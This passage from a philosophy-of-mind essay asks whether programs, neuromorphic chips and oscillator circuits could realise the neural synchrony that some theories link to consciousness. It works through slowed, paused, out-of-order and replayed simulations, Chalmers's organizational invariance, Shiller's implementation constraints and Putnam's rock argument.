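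The second requirement excludes those writes because they coincide whether or not the oscillators are coupled. The clock and the scheduler cause the physical coincidence, while coupling causes the represented synchrony.

### Does a common drive count?

A clock synchronizes circuits by driving them all from one source. Excluding all synchrony that has a common source would be too strict, because some synchrony in brains also has one, such as a neural relay. But researchers do discount some synchrony of this kind, such as the shared response to a picture in the 2025 adversarial test.

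A neural relay differs from a clock in two relevant ways. The relay can receive signals from the groups it drives, so their activity can alter its timing, whereas the phases stored in a chip have no effect on the clock. A theory about binding also requires synchrony to separate one object's features from another's, but the clock drives the circuits for both objects alike.

Many chips switch off the clock to idle circuits, so the drive is selective, but the selection depends on which circuits have work to do, not on which contents belong together. A clock therefore seems to be the wrong kind of common drive for any theory on which synchrony groups contents.

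The coupling requirement creates a different problem for programs. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, points out that neurons stimulate each other directly, while the activations of a digital neural network sit in memory until a processor loads and alters them. Likewise, a phase of 1.0 stored in one memory cell has no direct effect on a phase of 0 stored in another.

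Shiller illustrates the worry with an imaginary machine that takes in a frozen brain and builds a new one, also frozen, in the state the first would have reached a moment later. When the machine is repeatedly fed its own output, it produces a series of brains that matches the activity of a conscious person. Shiller's intuition is that the series wouldn't be conscious. A program that reads old phases from one set of memory cells and writes new ones to another works similarly.

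Shiller doesn't treat this as proof, and is ambivalent about how much most such constraints matter. A functionalist can answer that changing one oscillator's old phase would change the other's new phase, and that this is enough influence. Neurons also usually need a synapse between them to pass on a signal. If this answer is right, the program couples the phases, though it still doesn't couple the physical timing of the two writes.

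### Spiking chips and time

In some chips, the physical timing of events does affect the result. Neuromorphic chips borrow features from brains. Shiller's 2026 paper describes three: IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker. Their processors keep settings in local memory and exchange short messages, much as neurons exchange spikes. The chips don't all handle time the same way.

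In the simplest scheme, a processor sends a message containing only a neuron's identity as soon as that neuron fires, and the receiver treats the time of arrival as the time of the spike. A 10-microsecond network delay shifts a spike in a 40 Hz rhythm by 0.14 degrees, which hardly matters, but a 3-millisecond delay shifts it by 43 degrees and might keep the receiving neuron from firing. A readout in this scheme responds to physical coincidence, as it does in a brain. SpiNNaker comes close to this scheme when it runs in real time, although each of its processors updates its neurons at regular intervals, typically every millisecond.

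Other chips work in ticks, which on TrueNorth normally last 1 millisecond. At that length, spikes at 0.1 and 0.9 milliseconds count as simultaneous, while spikes at 0.99 and 1.01 don't, although they are much closer together. On Loihi, the processors start a new tick only when all of them have finished the previous one, so a tick is a unit of simulated time and can take varying amounts of physical time.

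A third possibility is to attach a time stamp to each spike. The messages can then arrive late or in the wrong order, like the dated letters in Dennett and Kinsbourne's example, as long as the receiver waits and sorts them before acting. Two spikes with the same stamp count as simultaneous even if one message arrives well after the other. We therefore can't tell from the label "neuromorphic" or "spiking" whether physical coincidence matters in a chip.

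Such chips tend to keep different users' computations apart. Shiller notes that chips that store temporary data locally are hard to share, because their circuits can't easily switch to another user's input. Accidental coincidences like those Alice's and Bob's simulations produce would therefore be less common.

### Circuits that really oscillate

Physical coupled-oscillator circuits don't store the phase as a number. A common component is the ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. The signal comes back inverted after each trip around the loop, so the voltage keeps switching between high and low. With five inverters that each take 20 picoseconds, a trip lasts 100 picoseconds. A full cycle takes two trips, or 200 picoseconds, so the frequency is 5 billion hertz.

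If a resistor connects two rings with similar frequencies, current flows whenever their voltages differ and pulls their phases together, without a processor calculating a sine. A gate whose output is high whenever exactly one of the two voltages is high can read out the phase difference. If each ring's voltage is high for half of each cycle, the gate's output is never high at a phase difference of 0 degrees, high half the time at 90 and always high at 180.

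Some of these circuits also have a common drive, a signal fed to every oscillator at twice its own frequency, which leaves each one with two stable phases half a cycle apart. The coupling determines which phase each oscillator adopts, and the pattern of phases is the answer to the problem the circuit is solving. Synchrony can be meaningful here despite the common drive because the drive doesn't determine the part of the phase that carries information.

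These circuits meet the requirement that synchrony arise from physical coupling, but a tolerance in milliseconds is too coarse for them. Three milliseconds is 15 million cycles at 5 billion hertz, so each peak of one oscillator falls within three milliseconds of millions of peaks of the other, whether or not the two have locked. A tolerance of 43 degrees of phase, or 24 picoseconds, distinguishes a pair that stays in step from a pair that drifts.

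## Simulated time that is slowed, paused or computed out of order

A ring oscillator's circuitry determines how fast it runs. A program that stores phases can go through the same sequence quickly or slowly, pause for a year partway through, or start computing later phases before it has finished the earlier ones.

The table compares four ways of producing one simulated second of two coupled, synchronized 40 Hz oscillators. "Rate" is the number of cycles per physical second while the program is running, and "duration" is the physical time from start to finish.

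| | Phase relations | Causal order | Rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running 100 times slower | Preserved | Preserved | Changed | Changed |
| Running at normal speed with a long pause | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Changed |
| Computing out of order and correcting the errors | Preserved in the final result | Preserved in the final result | No steady rate | Depends on the hardware |
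| Playing back a recording at normal speed | Preserved | Lost | Preserved | Preserved |

### Speed

Researchers who simulate brain circuits state a simulation's speed as a real-time factor, the wall-clock time divided by the simulated time. At a factor of 100, a 25-millisecond cycle takes 2.5 seconds. A 2-millisecond gap between two spikes takes 200 milliseconds, which is still 28.8 degrees of the cycle.

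*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up simulations of one model. The model represents the cortex beneath about a square millimetre of the brain's surface, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. The model's neurons fire irregularly and not in step, so the last two columns show what each speed would do to a 40 Hz rhythm.

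| System | Real-time factor | One 40 Hz cycle | A 2 ms gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 20 | 500 ms | 40 ms |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 25 ms | 2 ms |
| IBM INC-3000, 2022 | 0.25 | 6.25 ms | 0.5 ms |
| neuroAIx, 2023 | 0.05 | 1.25 ms | 0.1 ms |
| BrainScaleS, as of 2025 (smaller version of the model) | 0.0001 | 2.5 µs | 0.2 µs |

A fixed tolerance of 3 milliseconds gives strange results at both ends of this table. On SpiNNaker in 2018, two spikes 2 milliseconds apart in simulated time would not have counted as coincident, because the machine produced them 40 milliseconds apart. A year later they would have counted, mainly because the software had improved. On neuroAIx, a whole cycle fits within the tolerance, so even two groups firing in opposite phase would count as coincident.

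A theorist could multiply the tolerance by the real-time factor, which gives 60 milliseconds for the 2018 run and 0.15 milliseconds for neuroAIx. The argument for doing so is that milliseconds matter in a brain because a neuron's response to a spike fades within a few of them, and in a slowed simulation the response fades more slowly. But a tolerance that scales with the real-time factor is a fraction of a cycle, so the theorist has replaced a requirement about time with one about phase.

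Someone could accept this and still insist on physical oscillations. BrainScaleS has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron, so voltages in the chip physically rise and fall, 10,000 times faster than in a brain. Two spikes can physically coincide at a receiving circuit whose response is also 10,000 times faster. In a digital simulation, the program doesn't compute the speed at which it runs. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes obtaining that speed by counting the hardware's clock cycles and converting the count into seconds.

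Much slower runs are possible in principle. According to *The pen and paper argument*, which Vasco reposted from the Computational Functionalism Debate website, if computational functionalism is true, a person could carry out a conscious algorithm by hand, however many years that took. At one minute per simulated millisecond, a 40 Hz cycle would take 25 minutes. Shiller imagines a publisher that issues a yearly atlas showing the state of every neuron in one brain, which its editors work out from the previous edition. If each edition showed the brain 1 millisecond later, the same 40 Hz cycle would take 25 years.

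Many people find it absurd that a series of books could be conscious, but the books differ from a brain in much more than speed. Shiller thinks the problem is that the parts of such systems lack the unity that the parts of a brain have. A better test of whether slowness matters would change only the speed.

### Does a slower mind notice?

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* argues that running slower than real time makes no difference to a simulated mind if its environment is also simulated, because a simulated clock slows down along with the person looking at it.

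A simulated mind in contact with the outside world would notice if its simulation were slowed. At a hundredth of normal speed, a spoken word that takes one second would seem to last 10 milliseconds. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that for many computers, correct timing is part of the task. Their example is Pac-Man on the Atari 2600, whose processor had to update the picture while the television's beam was drawing it, at one line every 63.6 microseconds. Updating too early or too late could spoil the picture. They suggest that the brain is also a computing system with deadlines.

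This is a good reason to include timing in an explanation of how a brain catches a ball, but it gives less support to a requirement fixed in milliseconds. If someone slowed the Atari and its television by the same factor, the processor would still meet every deadline, though the player would notice the slowdown. The deadlines depend on how fast a system runs relative to its surroundings, so a simulation that includes both can preserve them.

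Ramezani (2014), in *Causal Event Networks*, takes the opposite view, that consciousness would fail if every process slowed down uniformly. He recognizes that a loss of synchrony can't explain this, since uniform slowing preserves synchrony. He proposes instead that consciousness needs a minimum density of computational events along causal paths. As an invented example, if the threshold were 100 successive events per second and a brain normally had 200, slowing it by a factor of 100 would reduce the rate to 2. The brain would lose consciousness, though it would still go through the same states.

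Ramezani postulates this without claiming to have shown it. It would be hard to test, because the slowed person would eventually say and do everything the normal person does. It is also unclear how to apply it to a computer, which may execute billions of instructions per second while the neurons it simulates exchange hardly any spikes. Anil Seth's biological argument that minds depend on physical time doesn't require such a threshold.

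### A pause of 1,000 years

Campero and colleagues quote Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. Would the experience stretch over that time, or would the subject feel nothing during the pause?

Suppose the program with two coupled oscillators stops when their phases are 0.335 and 1.167 radians. A thousand years later it resumes and computes 0.661 and 1.345, the same values it would have computed without the pause, and nothing in the simulation records the delay.

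Geoffrey Lee's view that a felt property lasts as long as its physical correlate offers one way to approach Shiller's question. If the correlate is the stored state, the experience lasts 1,000 years, although the subject can never remember it as long or react to its length. If the correlate is the activity of updating that state, the experience stops when the program pauses and continues when it restarts. Alternatively, the pause may end one experience and the restart may begin another. Ramezani's proposal that a conscious process can't be split into separate stretches of time suggests this last possibility.

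Shiller's second question, about a computer whose clock ticks once per millennium, makes both the stored-state answer and the activity answer look stranger. If nothing is felt while a computer is motionless, the subject's experience would come in brief episodes, centuries apart. The voltages in ordinary chips are also settled for short periods between clock edges, so the experience of a mind on a 3 GHz processor might stop and restart billions of times per second. If stored states are enough for experience, there are no such interruptions, but a switched-off hard disk might be in pain for as long as it holds the right data.

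Slowing a program and pausing it may be the same operation. An engineer can make a simulation run 100 times slower by lowering the clock frequency, or by leaving the clock alone and letting the program run for 1 millisecond out of every 100. Anyone who thinks that slowing preserves experience but pausing interrupts it needs to explain why these two methods would affect experience differently.

Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that an operator can suspend a language model indefinitely between two words, or even while it is computing a word, without affecting the output. No one can do this to an animal in practice, because "the cat would catch the mouse". Shanahan resists the conclusion that such a system could have only isolated, momentary experiences, because information about the conversation so far affects every new word. He also suggests that there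 may be no further fact to discover about how such a system experiences time.

Pausing has a more definite implication for synchrony theories, because it can make unsynchronized oscillators appear synchronized. Suppose two uncoupled oscillators run at 40 and 47 Hz. Over one simulated second their phase difference goes through seven full turns, so a phase-locking value averaged over that second is zero. If the program is paused for 99 seconds partway through and an analyst samples the stored phases at regular intervals of wall-clock time, 99% of the samples show the same phase difference, and the phase-locking value is 0.99. A theorist who applies such a measure to stored phases therefore has to use simulated time.

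### Processors that run ahead

A simulation can advance in unequal steps. In a discrete-event simulation, the program keeps a list of upcoming events, sorted by simulated time, and jumps from one to the next. If a neuron fires at 10 milliseconds and nothing else happens until 35, simulated time goes straight from 10 to 35. The program never stores a phase for the 20-millisecond point, though it could calculate one if another part of the model needed it.

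Large simulations spread events over many processors, which may then handle them out of order. A processor may have simulated everything up to 30 milliseconds when another sends it a spike that should have arrived at 15. One solution is for every processor to wait before handling an event until no earlier message can still arrive. In "Virtual Time" (1985), the computer scientist David Jefferson proposed letting processors run ahead and, when a message arrives late, undo the work they did beyond that message's simulated time.

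Suppose processor B has handled spikes stamped 10 and 20 milliseconds. Its group of neurons then fired at 30, and B sent a message about this to processor C. Now a spike stamped 15 arrives from processor A.

1. B restores a copy of its state that it saved after handling the spike at 10.
2. B sends C an "antimessage" that cancels the spike at 30.
3. If C hasn't acted on that spike, the message and antimessage delete each other. If it has, C undoes its own work too.
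4. B handles the spike at 15 and then the one at 20 again. With the extra input, its neurons now fire at 22.

No processor has to go back to a time before the earliest time stamp among the unfinished events and the messages still in transit. Jefferson called this earliest time stamp global virtual time. Once it passes 22 milliseconds, B's new result won't have to be undone. The system can then delete old copies and carry out actions that it can't undo, such as printing. Lamport's method derives numbers from the causal order of events, whereas Jefferson's starts with the time stamps and makes the results agree with them.

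Suppose that another group of neurons, on processor D, also fires at 30 milliseconds. Before the correction, B's group and D's group fired together. After it, B's group fires 8 milliseconds before D's, a phase difference of 115 degrees at 40 Hz. If synchrony binds features into one experience, did the simulation briefly contain an experience in which the features represented by these two groups were bound?

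Someone who requires only correct phase relations will find it hard to deny that the undone work counts. That work was a correct simulation of a network that never received the spike at 15. Its events had the right causal order, and processor C may have acted on the synchrony before undoing its own work. But if undone work counts, a simulation can contain extra experiences that no one remembers, and their number will depend on delays in the cables between processors.

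The alternative is to count only results that the system can no longer undo. This is odd too, because no phase changes and no neuron fires when global virtual time passes 22 milliseconds. It seems unlikely that an experience could depend on bookkeeping, or that a late message could determine whether the first version had been felt.

The two answers resemble Dennett and Kinsbourne's Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. In the Orwellian account, the subject has an experience that the system then erases, while in the Stalinesque account, the experience occurs only once the final version is ready. Engineers could have a complete record of what every processor did and when, and still be unable to decide between the accounts, whereas one might hope that better measurements would decide between them in the brain. Dennett and Kinsbourne could take this as support for their claim that the accounts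 differ only verbally, while an opponent could say that it shows the need for a theory of which physical processes matter.

### Guessing a whole trajectory

Parallel-in-time methods depart further from the simulated order by first estimating a system's entire history and then correcting all its moments together. The idea goes back at least to a 1964 paper by the computer scientist Jürg Nievergelt.

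In the two-oscillator example, the phase difference d starts at 1.0 radian, and each simulated millisecond changes it according to this rule:

new d = d − 0.2 sin d

The next three values, computed in order, are 0.832, 0.684 and 0.558. A parallel-in-time program might start by guessing 1.0 for all three. It applies the rule to every guess at once and also calculates the rule's slope, 1 − 0.2 cos d, which is 0.892 when the difference is 1.0. The slope gives the approximate effect of an error at one millisecond on the value at the next.

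- At 1 millisecond, the rule gives 0.832. The guess was 0.168 too high.
- At 2 milliseconds, the rule applied to the guess of 1.0 also gives 0.832. To correct for the error of 0.168, the program subtracts 0.892 × 0.168 = 0.150 and gets 0.682.
- At 3 milliseconds, the program starts from 0.832 again. The guess for 2 milliseconds now looks 0.318 too high, so it subtracts 0.892 × 0.318 = 0.284 and gets 0.548.

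A second round starts from these improved values:

| | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After round 1 | 0.832 | 0.682 | 0.548 |
| After round 2 | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.558 |
| Computed in order | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.558 |

Parallel hardware can correct 1,024 milliseconds in about ten stages instead of going through them one by one. Each correction multiplies by one number and adds another, and a program can merge two such operations into one, so the hardware can merge the corrections in pairs at each stage.

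Researchers now use this approach for recurrent neural networks, whose state at each step depends on the previous state. Yi Heng Lim and colleagues reported in 2024 that it could evaluate such models up to a thousand times faster than computing the steps in order. In 2025, Federico Danieli and colleagues at Apple used it to train recurrent language models with 7 billion parameters. Also in 2025, Xavier Gonzalez and colleagues showed that it works well for predictable systems, in which small errors shrink, and poorly for chaotic ones, in which they grow. The approach therefore suits a pair of oscillators that pull each other into step.

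### Which events carry the synchrony?

In the parallel-in-time program, no series of hardware events follows the course of the oscillation. The hardware can write the first versions of all three values to memory together, so the oscillators' states at 1 and 3 milliseconds are physically simultaneous. A theorist who locates the synchrony in the last write of each value faces the same problem, because in the final round the hardware can write the finished values for every simulated moment at once.

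The finished values still depend on each other. If the initial difference had been 0.5 instead of 1.0, all three values would have been different, and each would still follow from the one before it by the rule. This is enough for someone who requires only correct relations among stored phases, but not for someone who thinks synchrony must unfold in a physical process, with earlier phases giving way to later ones.

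The provisional values after round 1 are a harder case than undone work in Jefferson's scheme, because they aren't a correct simulation of anything. The program's rule takes 0.832 to 0.684, not to 0.682. One reason to exclude the provisional values is that they don't yet follow from each other by this rule. That is a better reason than inaccuracy, because the finished values are inaccurate too. The exact solution of the Kuramoto equation gives 0.583 at 3 milliseconds, so the finished value is off by 0.025, whereas the provisional value is only 0.010 away from the finished one. If the values should be excluded for not following the rule, then the relation between successive moments matters, and a list of nearly correct phases isn't sufficient.

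### Playing back a recording

Suppose someone records the phases of the two coupled oscillators at every simulated millisecond. A second program then sends the recorded phases to the rest of the system, one entry per physical millisecond, without computing any coupling. The phase relations, rate and duration are all correct. But if someone changes the first oscillator's recorded phase from 0.335 to 0.5, the next entry for the second oscillator is still 1.345, whereas in the original program it would have changed.

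A recording can also satisfy a requirement of physical coincidence. An experimenter could use recorded spike times to drive two electrodes so that they pulse within 2 milliseconds of each other, as the original neurons did. So whether a synchrony theory requires correct phases or physical coincidence, a theorist who doesn't want recordings to be conscious has to add another requirement, such as coupling.

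The philosopher Arnold Zuboff explored what happens without that requirement in "The Story of a Brain" (1981), in which scientists keep a man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give it pleasant experiences. After the brain is split in two, devices supply each half with the impulses it would have received from the other. Eventually every neuron is separated from the rest, and a device makes each one fire as it would have in the intact brain, but no neuron affects any other.

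If the experience survives this, neither the distance between the neurons nor the timing of their firing seems to matter. But in that case every possible experience is already happening, because suitable firings are always taking place somewhere, such as in other people's heads. The story is best read as an argument that at least one of the discarded conditions was essential. A synchrony theorist can say that the essential condition was timing, while a functionalist can say that it was the neurons' influence on each other.

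In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a digital copy of a man named Paul Durham counts to ten and notices nothing unusual, even as computers process his states in larger and larger jumps, in different places and out of order. Durham later develops the "dust theory", according to which a mind can assemble itself from states scattered at random through the universe.

The copy's failure to notice is weak evidence, because any run that produces the same states produces the same count and the same report, whatever the copy does or doesn't feel. Scattered computation is also less like dust than it seems. A program usually can't compute a tenth state without information about the nine before it, so the scattered states still depend on each other through some earlier or iterative calculation. Random dust has no such dependence, so a theory that requires causal order can accept a computation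 spread around the world and reject the dust.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

Requiring causal dependence leads to a problem that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). He describes a machine, Olympia, that performs one particular run of a computation by making a fixed series of simple movements, like a playback device. It would do the wrong thing if the input were different. Maudlin then attaches extra machinery that would take over in that case. On the actual run the input is the expected one, so the extra machinery never moves.

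With the machinery attached, the system would respond correctly to every input, so it counts as carrying out the computation. If someone jams the machinery, which is idle during the run, the system no longer counts as carrying out the computation, even though the physical activity during the run is the same. Maudlin concludes that consciousness can't depend on computation if it depends solely on the physical activity that takes place.

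Campero and colleagues cite a related comparison by Colin Klein, in which a videotape of someone's life can go through the same sequence of states without computing anything. Klein also observes that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This supports the view that consciousness depends on actual activity. However, Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory implies that inactive elements matter too.

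Replaying and computing can differ very little. Suppose a parallel-in-time program uses a correct recording as its guess. It applies the rule to every entry, finds no errors and stops, leaving the stored phases unchanged, as simple playback would. But the program has calculated every sine, and it would have corrected the later entries if someone had altered an early one. The part that would make those corrections is active during the actual run, unlike Olympia's idle machinery. Someone who requires coupling can point to this activity.

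Physical oscillators don't avoid Maudlin's problem entirely. If two connected ring oscillators were perfectly in step, no current would flow between them, and cutting the connection would change nothing until one of them drifted. In a real circuit, noise constantly pushes the rings slightly out of step and the current pulls them back, so the coupling that keeps them in step is physically active.

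## The argument that correct phase relations are enough

A recording can contain all the right phases without any of them affecting the others. Suppose instead that a program computes each phase from the others and uses the results to determine what happens next. Does it lack anything that a synchrony theory of consciousness requires? One argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. Synchrony theories give synchrony a job, such as selecting which features the brain processes together.
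2. The relative timing of neural activity does this job through its effect on a readout.
3. A program that compares stored phases reproduces this effect.
4. According to these theories, consciousness depends on whether something does the job.

If all four are true, the program has whatever synchrony contributes to consciousness, even if no events in the hardware coincide when the simulated neurons fire together. The program might still not be conscious, because a theory can also require other things, such as memory or attention.

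Suppose a simulated brain sees a red square and a green circle. The groups for "red" and "square" have a phase of 0 degrees, and those for "green" and "circle" have a phase of 180 degrees. For each pair of colour and shape, a simulated readout calculates (1 + cos d)/2, where d is the phase difference. The result is 1 for red and square and 0 for red and circle, so the program passes on "red square". Later steps use this pairing to answer a question or reach for an object.

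### Organizational invariance

The best-known support for the fourth premise is David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). His principle of organizational invariance holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. To specify an organization, one lists a system's components, the possible states of each, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. It leaves out what the components are made of and contains no durations.

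Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same work. If the final, all-silicon system felt nothing, then experience would either vanish when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or fade gradually. If it faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink while sincerely insisting that they see bright red, although nothing is wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon system has the same experiences as the original brain.

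In a second thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon backup for a small part of the brain, with a switch between the two. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch might change an experience of red into one of blue and back again. The person would never notice, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way.

This version is easy to adapt to synchrony. The backup can be a digital circuit that stores phases, updates them one after another, and sends spikes to the surrounding neurons at the right moments. If experience requires physically simultaneous activity inside the replaced region, flipping the switch could separate red from square in the person's experience, even though the person would continue to describe a red square as before.

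But the backup has to keep pace with the surrounding neurons, so the switch can't be used to test whether overall speed matters. Chalmers acknowledges this loophole. He thinks it would be arbitrary if a change of speed altered experience when nothing else could, but that is a judgement about plausibility and doesn't follow from the thought experiment.

In another of his examples, which bears more directly on coincidence, tiny people replace the neurons. Neighbours then take over each other's tasks, keeping written records of every component's state, until one person does all the work. The states that used to change simultaneously are now updated one at a time. If experience survives every stage, it doesn't depend on the components changing at the same time.

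Chalmers argues that the principle holds as a law of nature, not that it is logically necessary, but a law of nature is enough for a question about actual computers. More importantly, the principle applies only to systems that share the organization of a conscious one, and four phases and a readout share very little of a brain's organization. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle also doesn't imply that a silicon system with a brain's organization is possible.

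Mogensen also describes the principle as requiring corresponding states at corresponding times. A slow simulation of a brain qualifies if those times are steps in the computation, but not if they are physical times. Functionalists can disagree about this because functionalism alone doesn't straightforwardly imply that running the right program would make a digital computer conscious, as *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* explains.

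### Could synchrony itself be the experience?

A theorist could identify experience with synchronous neural activity itself rather than with the function it performs. Mogensen compares views of this kind to the claim that water is H₂O. People first picked out water by its role, as something transparent and drinkable, but another liquid with the same role wouldn't be water. Similarly, the binding problem might lead researchers to synchrony even if solving that problem isn't what makes synchrony an experience.

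Someone who defends the four-premise argument can ask what evidence favours the identity. Much of the case for synchrony theories is that synchrony seems able to bind features. The other evidence is mainly correlations, such as greater synchrony when people recognize a face. These fit equally well with the view that only the job synchrony does matters for consciousness.

The theorist must also say which kinds of synchrony count. If any physical synchrony counts, every clocked chip qualifies, but if only neural synchrony counts, the theory excludes computers by definition. According to Shiller, theories that identify experiences with kinds of neural activity face a general difficulty because dogs, fish and octopuses might not share the human circuits for pain. Synchrony theories are less vulnerable to this objection, since very different nervous systems can synchronize.

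The argument therefore applies only to theories in which synchrony has a function, and none of this refutes the identity. A theorist can also object to the fourth premise by accepting that synchrony has a function but denying that this function produces experience.

### Effects beyond the modelled readout

A model can leave out some effects of relative timing. The readout for the red square gives 0.94 for a difference of 2 milliseconds at 40 Hz, whichever group fires first. But many synapses grow stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires shortly after. A program with only this readout might pair the right features and still learn the wrong connections. The programmer could fix this by adding the sine of the phase difference, which is 0.48 when one group leads and −0.48 when the other does.

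Phases also leave out whole cycles. Suppose group A fires at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds and group B fires at 27, 52 and 77. B lags A by 27 milliseconds, but because each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, the phase difference is the same as for a lag of 2. A neuron that needs both inputs together would respond three times if the lag were 2 milliseconds, but only twice here, because A's first volley and B's last each arrive alone. To reproduce this, the program must also store when each group starts and stops firing. For brief bursts, correct phases aren't quite enough even to reproduce the neuron's response, although correct relations in simulated time may be.

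Whenever the timing of one neuron's firing affects another neuron, a programmer can add that effect to the model. This doesn't work as well for the electric field around synchronous neurons, because the computer would calculate the field without producing it.

Chalmers's principle allows a model to omit effects that never influence anything the brain does, since the organization only has to be detailed enough to determine the system's dispositions. Someone who thinks experience depends on such an effect will say that the principle uses the wrong level of detail.

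### Stored values that something else moves

Shiller's objections concern how computers implement an organization. One is that stored values are passive, since a processor has to read and change them, and another is that they move around. An operating system may put a program's data in different memory cells on each run, and a function may use a different region each time it runs. A program that keeps old and new phases in separate places moves every phase at every step. By contrast, a neuron stays in place for years, although its atoms are gradually replaced.

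Shiller's brain transducer takes in a frozen brain and builds its successor out of new atoms. Shiller's intuition is that using new atoms each time prevents the successive brains from being stages of one mind. The transducer also needn't destroy the old brain or build only one new one. If it built two, it would be hard to say which of them continued the original mind. Programs raise the same question, because a computer can copy a set of phases and continue the simulation from both copies.

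The case is suggestive, but it changes several things at once. Every brain in the series is frozen and made of new matter, and a machine does all the work. Shiller admits that it is hard to find examples that isolate one constraint, and claims only that the series might plausibly lack consciousness even if functionalism is true.

Engineers could largely eliminate relocation without changing any phase. Shiller suggests reserving particular memory cells for particular values, or building processors that store values where they compute with them. An engineer could permanently assign two neighbouring cells to each oscillator, one for the old phase and one for the new. So if relocation prevents consciousness, it does so only on some digital hardware.

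The passivity of stored phases is harder to remove, but Chalmers (2012) offers a reply in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He considers a demon who simulates a brain by changing marks on paper. The marks are as passive as stored phases, but the demon, which he calls "a kind of causal facilitator", makes them depend on each other as the neurons did. In his view, the experiences belong to the whole system, not to the demon. A processor could let one stored phase influence another in the same way.

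However, if the processor is part of what makes each phase active, all the phases share it. Shiller discusses a possible rule that would forbid this by requiring different parts of a mind to be made of different material. The rule would exclude ordinary processors, but Shiller cautions that it might also exclude human brains, since nobody knows how the relevant parts of a brain are divided.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, objects more broadly that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it by computation. Chalmers answers that a simulation reproduces any property that depends only on the pattern of causes among a system's parts. Flying is not such a property, because an aeroplane can keep all its internal causal relations while sitting on the ground, and neither is digestion, because it requires particular chemistry.

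A program seems able to select features using stored phases. KomplexNet actually recognizes more overlapping digits when it uses stored phases to tell them apart, which is good evidence that a program can do what synchrony does and not merely represent it. This doesn't answer Harnad's doubt about feeling. He suggests that the causal structure of feeling may be dynamic and not just computational.

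### Synchronized phases that are never equal numbers

If a program can do the job of synchrony with stored phases, one might expect synchronized phases to be equal numbers. They needn't be. In the two-oscillator program, the phases start at 0 and 1.0 radians. Suppose a programmer stores the second phase with 2.0 added to it, so that the stored numbers, a and b, are 0 and 3.0. The code then subtracts 2.0 wherever it uses b as a phase:

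new a = a + h × [ω + K sin((b − 2) − a)]

new b = b + h × [ω + K sin(a − (b − 2))]

After one simulated millisecond, the stored numbers are 0.335 and 3.167. Subtracting 2.0 from the second gives 1.167, as in the original program. Once the oscillators have locked with no phase difference, the stored numbers stay 2.0 radians apart around the circle. If the stored numbers were equal, the oscillators would be about 115 degrees out of phase.

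The readout subtracts 2.0 as well, so it responds most strongly to numbers that differ by 2.0, and everything the program does afterwards is unchanged. Equal numbers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for represented synchrony, which depends on how the program uses the values. This fits the view, which Campero and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Rosa Cao, that a representation depends on a downstream user with some practical purpose.

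In communication through coherence, travel times act rather like an offset. But the spikes must physically arrive at the right moment, whereas the program combines its two numbers only by subtracting one from the other.

Shiller considers the more drastic change of encrypting every stored value and decrypting it only inside the processor. The encryption would include random data, so two equal phases would have unrelated bit patterns. Shiller suggests that this might make consciousness less likely, because the stored patterns would no longer have an orderly connection with the values they encode. But the readout still receives the same decrypted phases, so encryption doesn't affect the job they do. Anyone who thinks encryption matters but a constant offset doesn't has to say how much disorder makes a difference.

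### Can a rock be synchronized?

If synchrony doesn't require equal numbers, a clever interpreter might be able to find it anywhere. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a general form of this worry in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary object implements every inputless finite-state automaton, a simple kind of computation in which each state determines the next.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock as the example. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in the same total physical state twice. Putnam divides this period into seven one-minute stages and labels the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered stages B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as an automaton that alternates between A and B would.

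The trick also works for oscillators. Someone could label a rock's successive stages with the phases of two oscillators, such as (0, 1.0), (0.335, 1.167), (0.661, 1.345) and so on. After 25 steps the two phases are almost equal, so by this labeling the rock has synchronized a pair of oscillators.

Chalmers replies that to implement a computation, a system must also be such that it would make the right transitions in situations that don't arise. The labels don't meet this condition, and neither does a recording, because they don't determine what would have happened if one of the phases had been different.

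He concedes that this requirement alone isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. One can then repair Putnam's method for any inputless automaton by assigning other dial settings to the states that don't occur on the actual run.

Chalmers therefore requires that a computation's state have separate parts, each normally in its own physical region, and that every combination of their values lead to the right next state. Two phases in whole degrees have 360 × 360 = 129,600 combinations, and a rock is very unlikely to have the right transition for all of them.

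This also excludes some unusual programs. A programmer could pack two phases into one number by multiplying the first by 360 and adding the second, so two phases of 90 degrees become 32,490. If each step advances a synchronized pair by 10 degrees, a table can simply list 36,100 as the successor of 32,490. The program never compares two phases, and another table can supply the readout's response. Shiller's imaginary Number Mapper works like this for an entire brain, and Shiller considers it unlikely to be conscious. The offset program, by contrast, keeps two separate values that affect each other.

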